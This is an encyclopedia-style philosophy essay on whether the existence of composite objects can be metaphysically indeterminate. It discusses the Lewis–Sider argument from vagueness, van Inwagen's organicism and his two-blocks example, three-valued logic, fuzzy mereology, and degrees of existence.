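# Metaphysical indeterminacy and the borderline existence of composite objects

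## What it means to say that a thing's existence is indeterminate

Metaphysical indeterminacy is indefiniteness that comes from the world itself. A question is indefinite when it has no clear yes or no answer, which people usually attribute to gaps in their knowledge or imprecise language. Some philosophers think that in some cases a person could know everything, speak with perfect precision, and still find the question open. They have proposed this for the future, quantum particles, the edges of mountains, and existence. Of these proposals, vague existence has the worst reputation. Hawley (2002) observed in *Vagueness and Existence* that many people find the idea unintelligible, but went on to defend a modest form of it.

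The usual examples are everyday objects. Castillo-Gamboa, in *The Argument from Determinate Vagueness*, describes a chair being assembled. At the start, the pieces of wood lie about the workshop and there is no chair. At the end, there is one. At some stage in between, perhaps when the legs are half in their sockets, it is not determinate that the pieces make up anything and not determinate that they don't. ("Determinately" is an operator on claims, and a claim holds determinately when nothing leaves it unsettled.) If it is indeterminate whether the pieces make up anything, it seems indeterminate whether the workshop contains one more object besides the pieces.

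Suppose someone finished a table yesterday and is starting to pull it apart. One piece is coming loose, and it is indefinite whether that piece is still part of the table. So it is also indefinite whether the table is the whole made of all the original pieces. But nobody doubts that there is a table. Much of the debate depends on distinguishing this case from the similar-looking case of the half-built chair, because the existence of something is in question only in the chair's case.

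### Composition and the Special Composition Question

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Material Composition*, some things compose a whole when they are all parts of it, no two of them overlap, and every part of the whole overlaps at least one of them. The requirement that no two of them overlap prevents double counting. The pearls of a necklace compose it, and so do its atoms, but the pearls and atoms together do not, because each pearl contains some of the atoms. A whole is a fusion of the things that compose it. The loosening table is then a borderline fusion of its pieces, because it definitely exists but it is indefinite whether they compose it.

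*When Are Objects Parts?* (van Inwagen 1987) calls the question of when things have a fusion the Special Composition Question, and puts it in practical form: given some objects that don't overlap, what would somebody have to do to get them to compose something? "Give them a fusion" is no answer, because it uses the notion at issue. The question asks only when composition happens, so a person could answer it without knowing what composition is. Van Inwagen compares this to arithmetic, where a student can learn from "every number except 0 has a reciprocal" which numbers have reciprocals without learning what a reciprocal is.

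There are only three kinds of answer to the question of when things compose a whole. Universalists hold that any things whatever do, so there is an object made of the Eiffel Tower and the Moon. Nihilists hold that nothing ever composes anything. Everyone else believes in restricted composition, the view that some collections of things compose a whole and others do not. Restricted composition fits common sense, but the restriction is hard to state. If it were contact, blocks built into a model cathedral would compose something, which seems plausible. But two people shaking hands would also bring a new object into being and destroy it on letting go, which is much less plausible. Van Inwagen also considered fastening, and defined two objects as fastened when, of the many ways of pushing and pulling on them, at most a few would separate them without damage. No exact number counts as "a few",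 so a rule of this sort has borderline cases.

The table and the chair differ more clearly under a test from Carmichael (2011), *Vague Composition Without Vague Existence*, which is whether any of the candidate parts is definitely part of the whole. A rock on the summit of Kilimanjaro is definitely part of Kilimanjaro, so the mountain exists, whether or not a rock near its foot is also part of it. When a board and a stump may or may not make a table, neither is definitely part of any such table, so nothing in the case guarantees that there is one.

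"The table's existence is indeterminate" should be read de dicto, as saying that it is indefinite whether the board and the stump compose anything. It is easily misread de re, as saying that there is something of which it is indefinite whether it exists. Carmichael calls the de re reading absurd, which seems right, since if there is such a thing then its existence is not in doubt. Korman, in *The Argument from Vagueness*, accepts indeterminate existence in the de dicto sense but denies that it implies indeterminate existence in the de re sense. Ordinary uncertainty has the same structure. A detective can be unsure whether there was a second burglar without there being some second burglar whom the detective is unsure about.

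### Where indefiniteness comes from

Williams (2008), in *Ontic vagueness and metaphysical indeterminacy*, sorts the main explanations of why the half-built chair is a hard case into three groups.

There are three explanations of why a question can seem to have no definite answer. The first is ignorance. There may already be a fact about whether a sea battle will happen tomorrow, and the question may seem open only because nobody can know the answer yet. The second is unsettled word meaning. Williams's own chair is a bluey-greeny colour, and it seems neither definitely blue nor definitely not blue. The chair has one exact shade, which a person could measure, but no rule for the word "blue" covers that shade. The third is the world. As a dead body decays, there is a moment when it is indefinite whether what remains still composes a single thing. A believer in metaphysical indeterminacy may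 say that this case involves no hidden fact or faulty word, and that the indeterminacy is in the world itself.

The fact that a case feels indefinite is poor evidence about the source of its indefiniteness. Epistemicists, who treat indefiniteness as a kind of ignorance, say that blue stops at an exact wavelength that nobody can find. Believers in an open future say that the sea battle is unsettled in the world. Williams adds that nobody has shown that the three explanations are the only ones, or that a single case can't involve two of them at once. Anyone who wants to place the source in the world therefore needs a further argument.

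Vagueness also differs from indeterminacy, although many writers use the words interchangeably. Philosophers tend to connect vagueness with higher-order indeterminacy, where it is indeterminate whether something is indeterminate, and with the sorites paradox: one grain of sand is not a heap, adding a single grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, and so, absurdly, no amount of sand is a heap. The open future need not have either feature. No series of tiny steps leads from "no battle" to "battle", and a believer in the open future has no particular reason to think it unclear whether tomorrow's battle is open. A series of tiny steps does lead from no chair to a finished chair, which is why much of the literature calls the half-built chair a case of "vague existence", though that term doesn't settle the source of the vagueness.

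The main argument against indeterminate existence relies on a theory of word meaning, which Sider (2003) explains in *Against Vague Existence* with the word "bald". Each cut-off in the number of hairs picks out a set of people, so a cut-off at 100 hairs gives one set and a cut-off at 101 gives another. Each set is a candidate meaning for "bald", and nothing in the way people use the word selects one of them. These candidates are the word's precisifications, the admissible ways of making it sharp. If a man with thinning hair falls into some of the sets and outside others, "he is bald" is true on some precisifications and false on others, and this is what it means for the claim to be indefinite. A claim holds determinately when it is true on every precisification.

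Supervaluationists and epistemicists both use precisifications, the candidate precise meanings of a vague word, but in different ways. Supervaluationists call a sentence true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither (Nolan 2004, *Vagueness, Multiplicity and Parts*). Epistemicists such as Timothy Williamson hold that one of the candidates is the real meaning and that nobody can know which. Both need a range of candidates, and both can describe the candidates for "bald" fairly precisely, as sets of people with no more than a given number of hairs.

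### The argument from vagueness

David Lewis, in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), used this picture of vagueness to attack restricted composition, and Sider later worked the attack out in more detail. The argument runs:

1. If restricted composition is true, then it is sometimes indefinite whether some things compose anything.
2. If it is sometimes indefinite whether some things compose anything, then it is sometimes indefinite what exists.
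3. It is never indefinite what exists.
4. So restricted composition is false.

Lewis supported the first premise by noting that people are more willing to accept that parts form a whole when the parts are close together, stick to one another, act jointly and stand out from their surroundings. Each of these conditions comes in degrees, and trading them off against one another adds to the vagueness. A restriction that respects these intuitions would therefore be vague.

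Sider supports his claim with a series of cases, which Korman illustrates with the head and handle of a hammer that start apart and end up firmly joined. Neighbouring cases differ very slightly, perhaps by a fraction of a nanometre in the distance between two atoms. If the head and handle compose nothing at the start and a hammer at the end, then either composition begins at an exact point between two neighbouring cases, or it is indefinite in some of the middle cases whether they compose anything. Sider thinks an exact point would be intolerably arbitrary, so he concludes that some of the middle cases are indefinite.

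Merricks's *Composition and Vagueness* (2005) and Donald Smith's *The Vagueness Argument for Mereological Universalism* (2006) both object that closeness, cohesion and the rest may only be evidence of composition, whereas Lewis and Sider assume that they settle whether it occurs. Smith compares knowledge: people reasonably treat a justified true belief as a sign of knowledge, although philosophers since Edmund Gettier have agreed that such a belief can fall short of it. The logical point seems right, but anyone who gives this reply, believes in hammers and rejects borderline cases must accept that some minute shift of the head on the handle brings the hammer into existence.

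### Why counting matters

The loosening table is a counterexample to the second premise as it stands. Merricks gives the example of a woman, Alice, and an atom that is drifting away from her. While the atom is neither definitely part of Alice nor definitely not, it is indefinite whether she is the fusion of all her original atoms, but she and each of the atoms still exist. Korman's example is a cat, Tibbles, with a billion definite parts and one borderline part. Whether or not the borderline part belongs to Tibbles, there are exactly a billion and two things in the example: the billion definite parts, the borderline part and the cat.

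The argument needs cases where the number of things depends on whether composition occurs. Suppose that the only concrete objects are two blocks, treated as having no parts of their own, and any fusion they may have. Suppose also that it is indefinite whether the blocks compose anything. There are exactly three concrete things if they do and two if they don't. Because the setup guarantees this, it is determinate that the blocks have a fusion if and only if there are exactly three concrete things.

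Given the link, it is also indefinite whether there are exactly three concrete things. Whatever follows determinately from a determinate truth is itself determinate. So if it were determinate that there are exactly three, it would be determinate that the blocks have a fusion. If it were determinate that there are not exactly three, it would be determinate that they have no fusion. Either result contradicts the setup, in which it is indefinite whether the blocks have a fusion.

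The payoff comes from writing that sentence out in logical notation, with *C* for "is concrete":

∃x∃y∃z (Cx ∧ Cy ∧ Cz ∧ x≠y ∧ x≠z ∧ y≠z ∧ ∀w(Cw → (w=x ∨ w=y ∨ w=z)))

In English, the formula means that there are three concrete things, all different from one another, and that anything concrete is one of them. The obvious way to defend restricted composition is to say that "compose" is vague, like "bald". Lewis thought that the vocabulary of parts and wholes was precise, but this is open to dispute, and Merricks thinks it is easier to attack than the claim that "exists" is precise. Sider avoids the dispute by counting concrete things, because the formula doesn't contain "part", "compose" or "block".

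A sentence that says how many concrete things there are contains "and", "or", "if", "not", identity, the predicate *C* and the two quantifiers, "there is" and "every". There are infinitely many numbers and sets, so without *C* every sentence giving a finite count would be plainly false rather than indefinite. Korman explains that *C* is shorthand for a list of exclusions (not a number, not a set, not a proposition and so on) and that the argument only needs a list whose categories have no borderline members. If there is such a list, and the other logical words are precise, the quantifiers are the remaining possible source of indefiniteness. Sider replies that an unrestricted "there is" can't have two candidate meanings, because the narrower one would leave something out and so would not be unrestricted.

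That reply assumes that an indefinite sentence must contain a word with more than one precisification. Sider states the assumption openly and grants that it may be inconsistent with the view that vagueness is in the world. Merricks's reconstruction of the argument divides the third premise into two claims: that if it is sometimes vague whether something exists, then the word "exists" is vague, and that the word "exists" is not vague. A believer in metaphysical indeterminacy can accept the second claim, deny the first, and conclude that the indefiniteness comes from somewhere other than the word.

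Van Inwagen rejects the third premise, as do Korman, Elizabeth Barnes and the philosophers who treat existence as a matter of degree. Barnes's theory of metaphysical indeterminacy is closely related to one that Williams has proposed. Those who reject the premise disagree about the quantifiers. Castillo-Gamboa reports that Barnes accepts several precisifications for "there is", while Korman holds only that sentences about how many things there are can be indefinite. Other philosophers accept the conclusion and say that things always have a fusion, or that they never do. Merricks, Smith and Ned Markosian allow a sharp cut-off, and Carmichael denies the second premise by supplying a definitely existing borderline fusion in every hard case. Van Inwagen concedes an unusual amount to the other side. By Merricks's account he does not dispute the first two premises, and he agrees with Lewis and Sider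 that a theory of vague words can't explain indefinite existence. Lewis and Sider take that to refute restricted composition, but van Inwagen concludes that the indefiniteness is in the world.

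## Van Inwagen: organisms that neither definitely exist nor definitely fail to exist

Van Inwagen thinks the existence of organisms can be indeterminate. In *Material Beings* (1990), he answered the Special Composition Question by saying that things compose a whole only if their activity constitutes a life. Nolan (2010), in *Metaphysical Language, Ordinary Language and Peter van Inwagen's Material Beings*, reports that the full answer adds the trivial case of a single particle with no parts, which composes itself. Van Inwagen calls such particles "simples", and Mancin explains in *On the Problem of Vague Existence* that the argument does not depend on whether they are quarks or something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ordinary Objects* calls van Inwagen's position organicism.

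If organicism is true, there are far fewer things than people suppose. Nolan points out that there would be no planets, mountains, cups or dead bodies, or even hands and brains. Where people see a chair, there are only simples arranged chair-wise. Van Inwagen thinks ordinary people still speak truly, though loosely, about chairs, much as someone who accepts Copernicus can still say that the sun moved behind the trees.

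For van Inwagen, the half-built chair is therefore not an example of indeterminate existence. Strictly speaking, there will never be a chair, so its existence is never unsettled. It is only indefinite whether some simples, all of which definitely exist, are arranged chair-wise, because the phrase "arranged chair-wise" is vague. Indeterminate existence occurs only in borderline cases of life.

### Lives and their edges

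Van Inwagen leaves the definition of life to biologists but sets three conditions that a life must meet, which Atkinson (2016) lays out in *A Reply to Anders’ ‘Mind, Mortality and Material Being’*. A life is an event, and it must be well-individuated: someone who observes a life now and a life later can tell reasonably clearly whether they are the same one. It must maintain itself, unlike the jet of a fountain, which needs a pump. It must also be "jealous", meaning that the same simples can't constitute two lives at once. An organism lasts as long as its life does, although its simples come and go.

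To justify making an exception for organisms, van Inwagen starts, as Descartes did, from the certainty that he himself exists. He believes that he is a material thing, and he argues that thinking requires a unified, organised interaction of parts, which simples can't produce just by coming together. He concludes that he must be a composite thing and that nihilism must therefore be false.

Mancin reconstructs a different argument that van Inwagen gives against universalism. Suppose that any simples always compose something, and that they compose the same thing however far apart they drift. Most of the simples that composed a given person in 2002 are now scattered. If universalism is true, they still compose whatever they composed then, so the person should now be scattered too. The argument requires that a person be wholly present at each moment. Someone who thinks that people have temporal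 parts, one for each stretch of their lives, can reply that the simples of 2002 composed only the 2002 part.

Simples are parts of an organism when they are caught up in its life, and it can be vague whether they are. In a passage about Alice that Merricks quotes, van Inwagen writes that being caught up in a life is "like being tall, a matter of degree". When Alice eats a piece of bread, its simples do not all become parts of her at some exact moment between the first bite and the end of digestion. At some moments there is no right answer to whether they are parts of her.

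This alone gives only borderline parts, like Merricks's drifting atom. Mancin presents van Inwagen as moving from vague parthood to vague composition and then to vague existence, but the last step needs a case in which it is indefinite whether the activity of the simples amounts to a life at all. In such a case, none of the simples is definitely part of an organism, and nothing else guarantees that there is an organism for them to be part of.

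Merricks and Smith object to Lewis that a vague feature may be only a sign of composition. This objection doesn't affect van Inwagen, because he offers a life as the condition itself that simples must meet to compose something. Merricks notes that almost no one else who believes in restricted composition offers a necessary and sufficient condition. Having offered one, van Inwagen can't easily say that the true condition might turn out to be sharp.

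### A death and a virus

Torza, in *Vague Existence*, illustrates the view with a version of Cicero's death in which he dies gradually in bed. Cicero is definitely alive at one time and definitely dead at a later time, with no apparent cut-off in between. So at some intermediate time it is indefinite whether he is alive. If simples compose something only when their activity constitutes a life, then at that time it is also indefinite whether the simples on the bed compose anything.

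Anyone who believes in corpses can avoid this conclusion by saying that a body lies on the bed throughout, and that the only open question is whether to call it alive. Van Inwagen can't say this, because on his view the simples of a dead body have no life together and so compose nothing. Once Cicero is dead, nothing man-sized is on the bed. Strictly, this also requires the assumption that anything with parts must be composed of two or more of them, as Pruss (2026) points out in *Does it follow from van Inwagen's answer to the Special Composition Question*. Pruss adds that this assumption holds if everything has at least one simple among its parts, which is how van Inwagen pictures the material world.

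In van Inwagen's sense, an organism can die in two ways, which Atkinson calls disruption and suspension. A life is disrupted when its simples separate, as they do in a bomb blast or after an ordinary death followed by about fifteen minutes of decay at room temperature, and it can never start again. A life is suspended when its processes stop but the simples keep their properties and their relations to one another, as they would if someone cooled a cat almost to absolute zero without damaging it, and it can resume. Fifteen minutes is a rough figure, and it is hard to believe that Cicero stops existing at one particular second of decay.

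Van Inwagen is inclined to say that the frozen cat still exists, but his account of composition implies that it doesn't if it is not alive. Skowronski's *Cryptobiosis and Composition* describes the amendment van Inwagen offers to people who think the cat isn't alive: things compose a whole if their activity constitutes a life or results from one. Skowronski then imagines a scientist who prints an exact copy of the frozen cat. Under the amendment, the original's simples compose a cat because they used to constitute a life, but the copy's simples, which never did, compose nothing, although the two are physically indistinguishable. Skowronski proposes instead that things compose a whole if they are disposed to engage in activity that constitutes a life, which would count both the original and the copy as cats.

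Neither amendment removes the indeterminacy. Suppose someone freezes a dying cat when it is indefinite whether it is still alive. Under van Inwagen's amendment, it is then indefinite whether the freezer contains a cat, because it is indefinite whether the simples' last activity before freezing constituted a life. Under Skowronski's, the answer depends on whether the simples are still disposed to live, which could easily be indefinite too. In either case, the indeterminacy could last as long as the simples stay frozen.

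A virus may be a permanent case of this kind. Torza argues that because it is vague whether a virus is an organism, it is vague whether there is a whole there or only simples arranged virus-wise. Biology textbooks usually define life by a list of characteristics. Mariscal, in *Life*, observes that most people who need the concept either ignore the marginal cases or accept that they are vague. In a 2018 post, Pruss tried out a definition on which a thing is alive if it represents itself without borrowing that ability from anything else. Because a virus relies on its host's machinery, it is unclear whether it meets this definition, and Pruss counted that in the definition's favour.

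The virus is in one respect a better example of borderline existence than Cicero. Cicero definitely existed at some time, so a philosopher who thinks that past things are as real as present ones can say that Cicero definitely exists and that only the date of his end is indefinite. That reply isn't available for a virus, because it may never have definitely been a whole.

If composition depends on life, the dispute over whether a virus is alive is about more than the word "life". It also affects whether the test tube contains anything larger than a simple, and we can ask that question without using "life" or any other obviously vague word. Van Inwagen built his later argument around a question of this sort.

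### The "sensible theory" of indeterminacy

In *Indeterminacy and Vagueness*, van Inwagen (2009) rejects what he calls the "sensible theory", the view that whenever a sentence is neither determinately true nor determinately false, this is because the conventions of language have left the meaning of some word or phrase incomplete. He finds the theory appealing and spends several pages arguing for it before he rejects it.

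The sensible theory works best for predicates, phrases such as "is bald" or "is tall" that apply to some things and not to others. Giving the meaning of a predicate means giving instructions for applying it, and no instructions cover every possible situation. People often have a good practical reason to leave them incomplete. Van Inwagen borrows Lewis's remark that nobody has ever been foolish enough to define "the outback" as an exact piece of land. So if it is indeterminate whether Fred is bald, that is because Fred is a borderline case of "is bald". According to the theory, every indeterminate sentence is indeterminate because of a borderline case of some predicate.

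Its defenders make an exception for predicates built entirely from logical vocabulary. One of these is "x = x", which amounts to "x exists". They argue that it can have no borderline cases, since only things that exist can be borderline cases of a predicate, and this predicate clearly applies to all of those. They add that a borderline existent would give rise to a very strange set, one for which it was indeterminate whether it had one member or none. Van Inwagen agrees with them about existence, but he thinks identity can have borderline cases, despite a well-known argument to the contrary by Gareth Evans.

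Van Inwagen uses an example to argue that what exists can be indeterminate even if existence has no borderline cases.

### Two blocks drift into contact

Suppose that things compose a larger whole if and only if they are in contact. Van Inwagen had rejected this answer long before, because of the handshake case, but it makes for a simple example. Now suppose that the world contains only two cubical blocks of the same size, which start apart and drift together until they touch.

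The structure of matter does not determine an exact instant at which contact begins. Van Inwagen says that physicists knew enough to see this before quantum mechanics. Mancin explains that contact is a matter of how electromagnetic fields interact. Torza makes the same point about soldering two pieces of metal, where no particular amount of subatomic interaction stands out as the minimum needed to join them. So at some moment *t*, it is indeterminate whether the blocks are in contact.

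It is indeterminate whether anything larger than either block exists at *t*. If there were definitely such a thing, there would definitely be something that had both blocks as parts, and the blocks would have to be definitely in contact. If there were definitely no such thing, they would have to be definitely out of contact. At *t*, the blocks are neither definitely in contact nor definitely out of contact.

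A defender of the sensible theory now has to find something in this tiny world that is a borderline case of "is larger than either block". Neither block qualifies, because they are the same size, and any parts they have are smaller.

That leaves their fusion, to which van Inwagen has two objections. First, it is not determinately true at *t* that the blocks have a fusion, so nobody can assert that their fusion is a borderline case of anything. Second, if there were a fusion, it would be twice the size of either block, and so a clear case of something larger. He sees no other remotely plausible candidate, though Carmichael has since proposed a borderline fusion that definitely exists.

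The objection about size seems stronger than the other one. A defender of the sensible theory might complain that the other objection depends on what people may assert, and that a thing could still explain something even if nobody were entitled to mention it. The objection about size avoids this complaint because, even if the fusion exists, it isn't the kind of thing the theory needs.

Van Inwagen contrasts the blocks with a case that the sensible theory handles well. Suppose that Socrates is borderline wise and that nobody is determinately wise. It is then indeterminate whether anyone is wise. This is easy to explain because the predicate "is wise" neither definitely applies nor definitely fails to apply to Socrates, and it definitely applies to nobody else. The explanation relies on Socrates definitely existing, and in the world of the blocks no definitely existing object can play the same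 role.

### How far the example reaches

Van Inwagen claims only that the sensible theory is wrong if the world of the two blocks is possible. Many philosophers would deny that it is possible as he describes it. Universalists think the blocks always have a fusion, and nihilists think they never do. Even an organicist should say that there is definitely nothing larger than either block, since blocks are not alive. The example is a model of how existence could be indeterminate, but it supports van Inwagen's own view only if it carries over to organisms.

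It does carry over. At the doubtful moment, there is no clear answer to whether anything on Cicero's bed weighs more than ten kilograms. Each simple and each living cell weighs far less than that, and Cicero, if he is still there, definitely weighs more. Nothing on the bed is therefore a borderline case of weighing more than ten kilograms. If organicism is true and dying is gradual, the sensible theory can't explain why the question has no clear answer.

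One way to resist van Inwagen's argument is to deny that the cases are indeterminate. Epistemicists will say that there is an exact distance at which blocks touch and an exact instant at which Cicero dies, and that nobody can find out what they are. The argument does not rule this out, because it assumes that contact is indeterminate at *t*.

One could also attribute the indeterminacy to the words "there exists". Torza describes the view, due to Hilary Putnam and Eli Hirsch, that quantifiers have several candidate meanings. Someone who holds it could say that "there exists something larger than either block" is true on one meaning and false on another, so the indeterminacy would come from language after all. Van Inwagen quickly dismisses this because he thinks quantifiers have no semantic values, so it makes no sense to call them vague. He regards Lewis's statement that they are not vague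 as a kind of category mistake too.

That claim about quantifiers is contentious, and much depends on it. The blocks example shows that no borderline object explains the indeterminacy. To conclude that the source is in the world, van Inwagen must also rule out an unsettled meaning for the quantifier. Sider, the best-known opponent of indeterminate existence, argues that an unrestricted "there is" can't have two candidate meanings. This argument would rule out an unsettled quantifier, so van Inwagen's case for indeterminate existence may need it.

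### Indeterminate existence without borderline existents

An open sentence, such as "x is larger than either block", has a variable where a name could go. Putting "there is an x such that" in front of it produces a complete sentence that is true, false or indeterminate. When van Inwagen says that existence can be indeterminate, he means only that for some open sentences, in at least some possible circumstances, the complete sentence is indeterminate and no borderline case of the open sentence explains why.

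Van Inwagen's claim that existence can be vague is purely de dicto. He agrees with Lewis that nobody could truly make the de re claim that there is an object whose existence is indeterminate. As Mancin points out, Lewis's attack on vague existence relied on the principle that if it were ever vague what exists, there would be such an object. Van Inwagen rejects this principle.

Van Inwagen now objects to the phrase "the vagueness of existence" because it suggests that there are borderline existents. This is a change of vocabulary since 1990, when he used that phrase as the title of the last chapter of *Material Beings*. In the later paper he calls only predicates and their component words "vague", and uses "indeterminate" for whether a whole sentence is true. Since "exists" has no borderline cases, it is not vague, although sentences about what exists can be indeterminate.

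In a footnote, van Inwagen says it is more plausible that the sentence "there is a borderline existent", said of the blocks at *t*, is indeterminate rather than false. The reason seems to be that it is indeterminate whether the blocks have a fusion at *t*, and if they do have one, its existence is unsettled. His official position is therefore that the sentence is never determinately true, so nobody who shares his view can properly assert it. This is weaker than denying that there are borderline existents, and some critics will feel that it keeps a little of the absurdity. The position is consistent, though, provided that one can reason with sentences that are neither true nor false, and according to Nolan the last two chapters of the book replace classical logic with a three-valued logic.

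### Whether the alternatives are worse

Van Inwagen admits that indeterminate existence is a mystery. He says people have some grasp of indeterminacy when they can trace it to a vaguely drawn boundary, but here they can't. He replies that any carefully worked-out account of the material world will either include indeterminate existence or have consequences that are more mysterious still. One of his two examples is that you and I don't exist. The other is that for every material thing and every moment, it is a necessary truth that the thing either determinately exists at that moment or determinately doesn't.

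Nihilism threatens the claim that you and I exist. A nihilist can reply, as van Inwagen does about chairs and planets, that there are simples arranged person-wise and that it is loosely true that people exist. Van Inwagen does not say this about people because he argues that thinking requires a composite thinker. A reader who thinks that many simples could produce a thought together, without composing anything that has the thought, will find nihilism much less mysterious.

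Philosophers who accept composite things but reject indeterminacy must say that each such thing begins and ceases to exist at an exact moment. Van Inwagen objects that those who explain persistence by temporal parts are also committed to each person's having an exact span of existence essentially. If a person's span were 81 years, 14 days, 11 hours, 53 minutes and eight and a half seconds, then on their view someone who lived a second longer would have been a different person. He concedes that they can avoid this by denying that there is any fact about which of a thing's features are essential, but he finds that idea more mysterious than anything in his own view.

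To deny borderline existence, believers in restricted composition who don't believe in temporal parts need only accept that Cicero has an exact last moment. This is hard to believe but easy to understand, and epistemicists already accept something similar about baldness. Van Inwagen prefers a claim he finds mysterious to one he finds incredible, but the opposite preference would not be unreasonable.

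Van Inwagen also points out that philosophers don't really understand self-reference, consciousness, time or free will, and that they should admit this without concluding that there are no such things. The comparison helps him less than he suggests, because people have excellent evidence that they are conscious before they have any theory of consciousness, and nobody has evidence of that kind for indeterminate existence. Someone who believes in corpses could watch Cicero's breathing weaken and stop, and describe everything there is to see without mentioning indeterminate existence. It enters the description only when one adds a theory about when things compose a whole.

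The case for indeterminate existence is therefore only as good as the case for a theory of that kind. Nolan reports that hardly any metaphysicians accept organicism, which he thinks is coherent but deservedly unpopular. Part of its appeal is that it seems to dissolve old puzzles about parts and wholes. Suppose someone fixes a fourth wheel to a three-wheeled antique car. The original car seems to be the four-wheeled car, but it also seems to be the part of that car that excludes the new wheel, and it can't be both. Organicism seems to avoid the puzzle by denying that there are cars. Nolan replies that van Inwagen allows that people can say true things about cars when speaking loosely, so they can ask the same question in loose speech, and he still has to answer it.

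But van Inwagen's argument for indeterminate existence doesn't depend on organicism. Mancin argues that any restriction of composition to things that stand in some physical or causal relation will produce similar cases, because it can always be indeterminate whether things stand in that relation. "Always" may be too strong, since Merricks is right that nobody has shown that every possible restriction is vague. Still, the relations actually proposed, such as contact, fastening and life, all come in degrees. A philosopher who adopts one of them and denies that composition begins at an exact point will have to find a borderline object in every hard case or accept that existence can be indeterminate.

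## Degrees of truth and degrees of existence

Anyone who accepts van Inwagen's conclusion about the blocks needs a way to reason with sentences that are neither true nor false. Classical logic treats every sentence as one or the other, so its rules for "and", "or" and "not" don't cover these sentences. Van Inwagen adds a third truth value, while Nicholas Smith (not the Donald Smith who objected to Lewis) adds infinitely many and says that existence comes in degrees.

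### Van Inwagen's third value

Van Inwagen writes 1 for determinate truth, 0 for determinate falsity, and ½ for being neither. His basic operator is "it is determinate whether", which is not quite the same as "determinately". It is determinate whether the blocks have a fusion if the question has an unqualified answer, and "no" counts as much as "yes". His table runs:

| p | not-p | It is determinate whether p | It is indeterminate whether p |
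|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ½ | ½ | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The last two columns contain no ½, so it can never be indeterminate whether something is indeterminate. Pelletier (2017), in *The Logic for Metaphysical Conceptions of Vagueness*, proves the same result for similar operators and concludes that repeating them can't express higher-order indeterminacy. Expressing it requires more values.

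The table applies only to complete sentences. Van Inwagen gave a further rule for "there is" in *Material Beings*, which Mancin sets out. It uses "full objects", which definitely exist, and "borderline objects", whose existence is indeterminate. A predicate's extension contains the objects it definitely applies to, and its frontier contains those for which it is indeterminate whether it applies. "There is an F" gets 1 if the extension of F contains a full object, 0 if the extension and the frontier are both empty, and ½ otherwise.

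Suppose it is indeterminate whether the two blocks touch, and let F be "is a fusion of the two blocks". The only candidate is a borderline object. If it exists, it is certainly a fusion of the blocks, so it belongs in the extension and the frontier is empty. "There is a fusion" therefore gets ½, and "it is indeterminate whether there is a fusion" gets 1. But "there is something of which it is indeterminate whether it is a fusion" gets 0, because nothing is in the frontier. The rule thus blocks the inference from the second sentence to the third. Mancin doubts van Inwagen's view that Lewis's attack relied on this inference.

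Borderline objects sound like the things van Inwagen says nobody can assert to exist. Mancin explains that he uses them only as an aid to thought. Strictly speaking, each one stands for simples that definitely exist, when it is indeterminate whether they compose anything.

Van Inwagen gives up the classical principle of bivalence, that every sentence is either true or false, and with it the law of excluded middle, that every sentence of the form "p or not-p" is true. According to Mancin, he still regards standard logic as an ideal and departs from it only in extreme cases, which include existence, parthood and identity. His reason is that lives have no exact edges, so some sentences about what exists are neither true nor false. Nolan calls this defence of three-valued logic surprising. Nolan judges van Inwagen's position coherent but doesn't thereby endorse the logic, since the commentary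 is mainly about whether there are ordinary objects.

### Parts that belong to a degree

Mancin reports that van Inwagen takes composition and existence to vary continuously, so that a full account would need as many values as there are real numbers. Van Inwagen settled for three because they were enough to answer Lewis.

For parthood, he suggested borrowing from fuzzy set theory, in which a thing can belong to a set to any degree from 0 to 1. Parsons (2011) developed the suggestion in detail in *Fuzzy mereology*, though he had no sympathy with it. In the resulting theory, each object corresponds to a fuzzy set of atoms, Parsons's word for simples. An atom deep inside Mount Taranaki is part of the mountain to degree 1, while one near its foot might be part of it to degree 0.4.

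It is harder to say to what degree a rock is part of the mountain, since the rock has vague edges too. Parsons's main proposal is to find the atom whose degree of belonging to the rock most exceeds its degree of belonging to the mountain, and to subtract the difference from 1. Suppose only one atom belongs more to the rock (0.9) than to the mountain (0.4). The rock is then part of the mountain to degree 0.5. But Parsons shows that other formulas also meet the formal requirements. One divides 0.4 by 0.9 to give about 0.44, and another gives 0.4. It is hard to see what fact about rocks and mountains could make one of these answers correct, and Parsons lists this excess of structure among the main problems for such theories.

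Degrees of parthood do not automatically produce degrees of existence. Parsons requires everything to have at least one atom as a part to degree 1, setting aside some cases with infinitely many atoms. Without this requirement, a thing whose only part was a single atom, to degree 0.5, would count by the main formula as definitely part of that atom, even though an atom has no parts except itself. If the two blocks are treated as atoms, a thing that had each of them as a part to degree 0.5 would break the requirement, while a thing that had both as parts to degree 1 would be their fusion, and nothing in the theory would make its existence unsettled. The theory therefore suits the loosening table, which definitely exists, much better than the half-built chair.

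### Things that are not quite all there

Nicholas Smith's *A Plea for Things That Are Not Quite All There* (2005) applies degrees to existence as well. Smith agrees with Lewis that vague composition would lead to vague existence, but holds that both are possible. He rebuilds two established formal theories, the logic of possibility and necessity and the theory of parts and wholes, to allow for degrees.

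In Saul Kripke's version of the logic of possibility, each possible world has a domain, the set of things that exist there, and a thing that exists in one world may be absent from another. If the domain is a fuzzy set, a thing can belong to it to degree 0.5, and that is the degree to which it exists in that world. Parthood can also hold to a degree. As the blocks drift toward each other, the degree to which they compose something and the degree to which their fusion exists can rise together.

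The rules for quantifiers over such a domain must reflect the degree to which each thing exists. The natural rule for "there is an F" gives each candidate the lower of two numbers, the degree to which it exists and the degree to which it is F. The value of the sentence is the highest of these results. For "everything is F", each candidate gets the higher of the degree to which it is F and one minus the degree to which it exists, and the value of the sentence is the lowest result. A thing that barely exists can therefore do little to make "there is an F" true or "everything is F" false.

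Suppose that the blocks exist to degree 1 and their fusion exists to degree 0.5. Then "there is something larger than either block" is true to degree 0.5, because neither block is larger than the other, and the fusion is definitely larger but only half exists. "There are exactly three concrete things" is also true to degree 0.5, because the third thing exists only to that degree. So is "there are exactly two", because it is false to the degree that the fusion exists. Sider assumed that if a sentence like these is indefinite, one of its words must have several candidate meanings. Here each word can have a single meaning, and the intermediate value comes from the domain.

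Lewis thought it absurd to suppose that there sort of is, and sort of isn't, a certain thing. A believer in vague existence can use the fuzzy domain to give this idea a definite meaning, namely that the thing belongs to the domain to an intermediate degree. Nor is it strange, on this approach, for a set to neither definitely have nor definitely lack a member, since fuzzy set theory routinely allows membership to degree 0.5. A critic can still insist that real domains are never fuzzy, but that is the claim in dispute.

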